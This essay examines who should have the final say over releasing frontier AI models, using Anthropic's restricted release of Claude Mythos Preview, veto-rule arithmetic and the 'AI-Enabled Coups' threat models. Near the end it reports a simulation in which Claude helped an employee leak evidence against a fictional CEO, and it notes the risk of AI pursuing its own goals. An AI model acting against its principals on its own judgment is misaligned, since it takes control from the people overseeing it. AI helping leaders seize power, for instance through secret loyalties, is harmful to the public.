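People with a veto can also abuse it. A safety officer might block a launch to win a budget dispute, or refuse everything because nobody is blamed for a product that never launched. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away sick patients. This is a good argument against an unlimited veto, but a chief executive can abuse an unlimited power to approve just as easily. A company can require written reasons for a stop and let other people lift it. Counting the stops won't reveal abuse,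 since frequent stops may mean that reviewers are alert or earlier work was poor.

Finally, a founder who cares about safety might stand up to investors better than a board would. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) argues that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each sincerely believe that the world would be best served if their own company won the race to very powerful AI, and also believe that the others can't be trusted with it. If so, we can't use sincerity to decide which of them should have the final say. Altman, who was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, testified that Musk wanted control of OpenAI partly because he wouldn't trust others with consequential decisions (Quartz, 2026). A founder who thinks that way is unlikely to listen to a safety team.

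The alternative to a strong founder has a mixed record. When Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2018, she believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Five years later, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped defeat that board.

### Who held back Claude Mythos?

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners, for defensive work. In tests, the model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turned them into working attacks on its own. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI's GPT-2 was the only earlier model initially withheld from all public use.

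*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by making the decision. The company had models of this class in February but didn't offer one to the public until June. Fortune (2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a product executive, as saying that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June because it felt more confident in its guardrails. The company blocks Fable 5's answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases a weaker model answers instead.

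The sacrifice may have been smaller than four months suggests, because ordinary testing would have taken some of that time anyway. Only nine weeks passed between the announcement of the restricted model on 7 April and the public release on 9 June. Although Anthropic gave up sales, it also kept using Mythos Preview for its own work. Its staff had an early version from 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Anthropic wrote in its risk assessment that the model was "used heavily" inside the company for coding and generating data.

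It is unclear who decided to limit the model's release. In the system card, Anthropic wrote only that "we decided" to do so. The Responsible Scaling Officer determined how the model changed the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, but that can't explain the restriction, because Anthropic said in a footnote that its safety policy did not require one. As chief executive, Amodei very probably approved the restriction, and he now defends it in public. The staff who tested the model may have persuaded him, or the directors may have asked for it.

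There is no public evidence that investors pressed for a release or that the directors were ready to give in, so the case doesn't show that a founder resists investors better than a board. It does show how much depended on discretion. The policy didn't require the restriction, so a less cautious chief executive could apparently have put Mythos on sale in April without breaking it.

Holding back a model also requires only the power to block its release. Amodei could have restricted Mythos in the same way even if he had needed other people's consent to release it.

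### Why one person's judgement is not enough

McCauley concluded from her time at OpenAI that governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. DIY Haven quotes her 2026 testimony that if one chief executive makes such decisions "and we have the public good at stake, that's very suboptimal". She had tried and failed to remove Altman, so she isn't a neutral witness, but her objection doesn't depend on his character. Even an honest chief executive can be wrong, and if one person has the final say, nobody else has the power to correct the mistake in time.

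Mistakes are becoming harder to spot. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests that those tests could no longer measure how capable it was. The company had to rely more on noisy trends and on the impressions of staff who used the model. Late in the process, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. It still judged catastrophic risk to be low, but it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model that AI was not yet dramatically speeding up research. A second opinion adds much more when the evidence consists of impressions than when a test gives a clear score.

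The person deciding also usually gains from going ahead. Suppose a release has a 99% chance of adding $10 billion to a company's value and a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The company is worth $500 billion, which is the most its owners can lose. Their expected gain is $9.9 billion and their expected loss is $5 billion, so the release is a good bet for them. But the expected harm is $20 billion, and most of it falls on people who own no shares and have no vote.

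Adding more executives or directors to the decision doesn't remove the financial conflict of interest if they hold shares too. At least one person whose consent is needed must have no financial stake in the company, as is true of Anthropic's trustees.

Outsiders can't check a chief executive's intentions either. Amodei answered Calvin's nine complaints with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, including the delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly and doesn't suspect a scheme, but he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Holding back Mythos protected the public, and it also spared Anthropic the blame for any attacks that customers might have carried out with it. When a decision is in the company's interest as well as the public's, outsiders can learn little from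 it about what the chief executive would do if the two conflicted.

It is easier to check whether a company follows its own rules. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic failed to publish its analysis of the model's risks when its policy required it. If the post is right, the lapse was fairly minor, but outsiders can establish such a lapse from dates and documents without guessing at anyone's motives.

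### One to stop, three to start

Under an asymmetric rule, any one of several people can stop a release, but all of them must agree before it goes ahead. The chief executive can be one of them. This rule prevents more of the dangerous releases but also delays more of the safe ones.

Suppose a company considers releasing 100 models, 10 dangerous and 90 safe. Anyone who reviews a model recognises a dangerous one 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time. A chief executive deciding alone would release two of the dangerous models and stop nine of the safe ones.

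Suppose that three equally accurate people must all approve a model, and that they make their mistakes independently. A dangerous model gets through only if all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But the probability that all three approve a safe model is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so they stop about 24 of the 90 safe models.

| Rule | Dangerous models released, out of 10 | Safe models stopped, out of 90 |
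|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Majority of three | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| One can stop, all three must agree to release | 0.1 | 24.4 |

Compared with a single decider, the asymmetric rule prevents about 1.9 more dangerous releases but causes about 15 more false stops. It is worth adopting if a dangerous release does more than eight times as much harm as a false stop.

The case for the asymmetric rule is weaker against a majority vote, which reduces both kinds of mistake. Replacing a majority vote with the asymmetric rule prevents about one more dangerous release but causes 22 more false stops, so a dangerous release would have to do about 23 times as much harm as a false stop to justify the change. That is surely true of a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, but it may not be true of a chatbot that flatters its users. A company could therefore keep the asymmetric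 rule for catastrophic risks and decide ordinary launches by majority.

These figures assume that the three people make independent mistakes. If they share a single judgment half the time, perhaps because they have read the same report or fear the same boss, the asymmetric rule lets through about one dangerous model in ten instead of almost none. It still stops about 17 safe ones. Three executives who report to the chief executive may therefore cause plenty of delay without adding much safety.

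Keeping stops short would reduce the delay from false stops. If one objection holds a launch for a week, 24 false stops would add a total of 24 weeks across 100 launches. Somebody outside the launch team would have to decide whether to extend each stop. Otherwise, a determined chief executive could wait a week and release the model anyway.

The rule also has to cover activities that continue without a new decision. An AI agent, for example, can keep working long after the person who set it up has moved to another job. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which it stops unless somebody renews it. A company could apply the same idea to its internal use of a new model.

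### When the company no longer needs its staff

These rules work only if people inside the company are willing to enforce them. Those people have some leverage because the chief executive needs their labour. In 2023, OpenAI's staff brought Altman back by threatening to leave. Employees could make the same threat to a chief executive who ignored a serious danger.

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems could do all of these people's work and obeyed one leader, their refusal would no longer matter. The paper is mainly about the seizure of a whole country.

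They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, so that military robots could pass an army's security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

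Mythos makes the danger of exclusive access easier to imagine. For several weeks, Anthropic's staff had a model that could break into widely used software, and the public didn't know about it. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company could in theory have used it to attack others.

A chief executive could ignore a safety team without staging a coup, as long as the company could keep running after the objectors left. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by the company's own models. Calvin included the figure among his complaints, and Amodei replied that it was ordinary business.

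If AI does 26% of the work, the staff still have plenty of bargaining power. Suppose a company would need 1,000 researchers without AI, and 150 of them would side with the chief executive in any dispute. At 26% automation, the company still needs 740 people, and a mass resignation would cripple it. At 90%, it needs only 100, and the 150 loyal researchers are more than enough. Until automation reaches that level, it may even strengthen the staff who remain, if they are the only ones who can supervise the AI, and their power could then disappear quite suddenly.

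Directors, regulators and courts learn about overruled warnings largely from employees and their messages. If AI systems run most of the tests and write most of the reports, fewer people will have the chance to notice that something is wrong.

### Could safeguards replace that restraint?

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has exclusive access. They want governments to supervise the leading AI projects more closely, set principles for government use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

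One objection is that the danger of a leader using AI to seize power is remote. Today's models can't run an army or a large company without people, and a leader who tried would face rivals with similar systems. Cowen hopes the leading companies will stay roughly even, which would make it harder for any one to dominate. That protection may not last if one company pulls ahead, and companies also give close competition as their reason for not pausing alone.

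Sharing access is also dangerous when the capability can be used to do harm. If Anthropic had given everyone access to Mythos in April, criminals would have had it as well as defenders. Sharing it with selected partners was a reasonable compromise, but the company chose them. A stronger arrangement would give access to evaluators and public bodies that the chief executive can't exclude.

Critics also doubt that the AI would stay obedient. A leader who used it to replace thousands of people would have to trust it with enormous power, and few people would be left to help regain control if it pursued its own goals. That risk makes a successful coup by one person less likely, but does little to make an attempt safer for everyone else.

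The AI could also refuse improper orders, as employees can now, though researchers disagree about whether that is a safeguard or a new danger. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which a fictional Amodei dismissed a safety warning and Claude then helped an employee leak the evidence. The lead researcher called this a loss of control, while an outside expert attributed it to the contrived scenario. A model that only declined to help would be easier to defend, because it would block the order without deciding what happens next.
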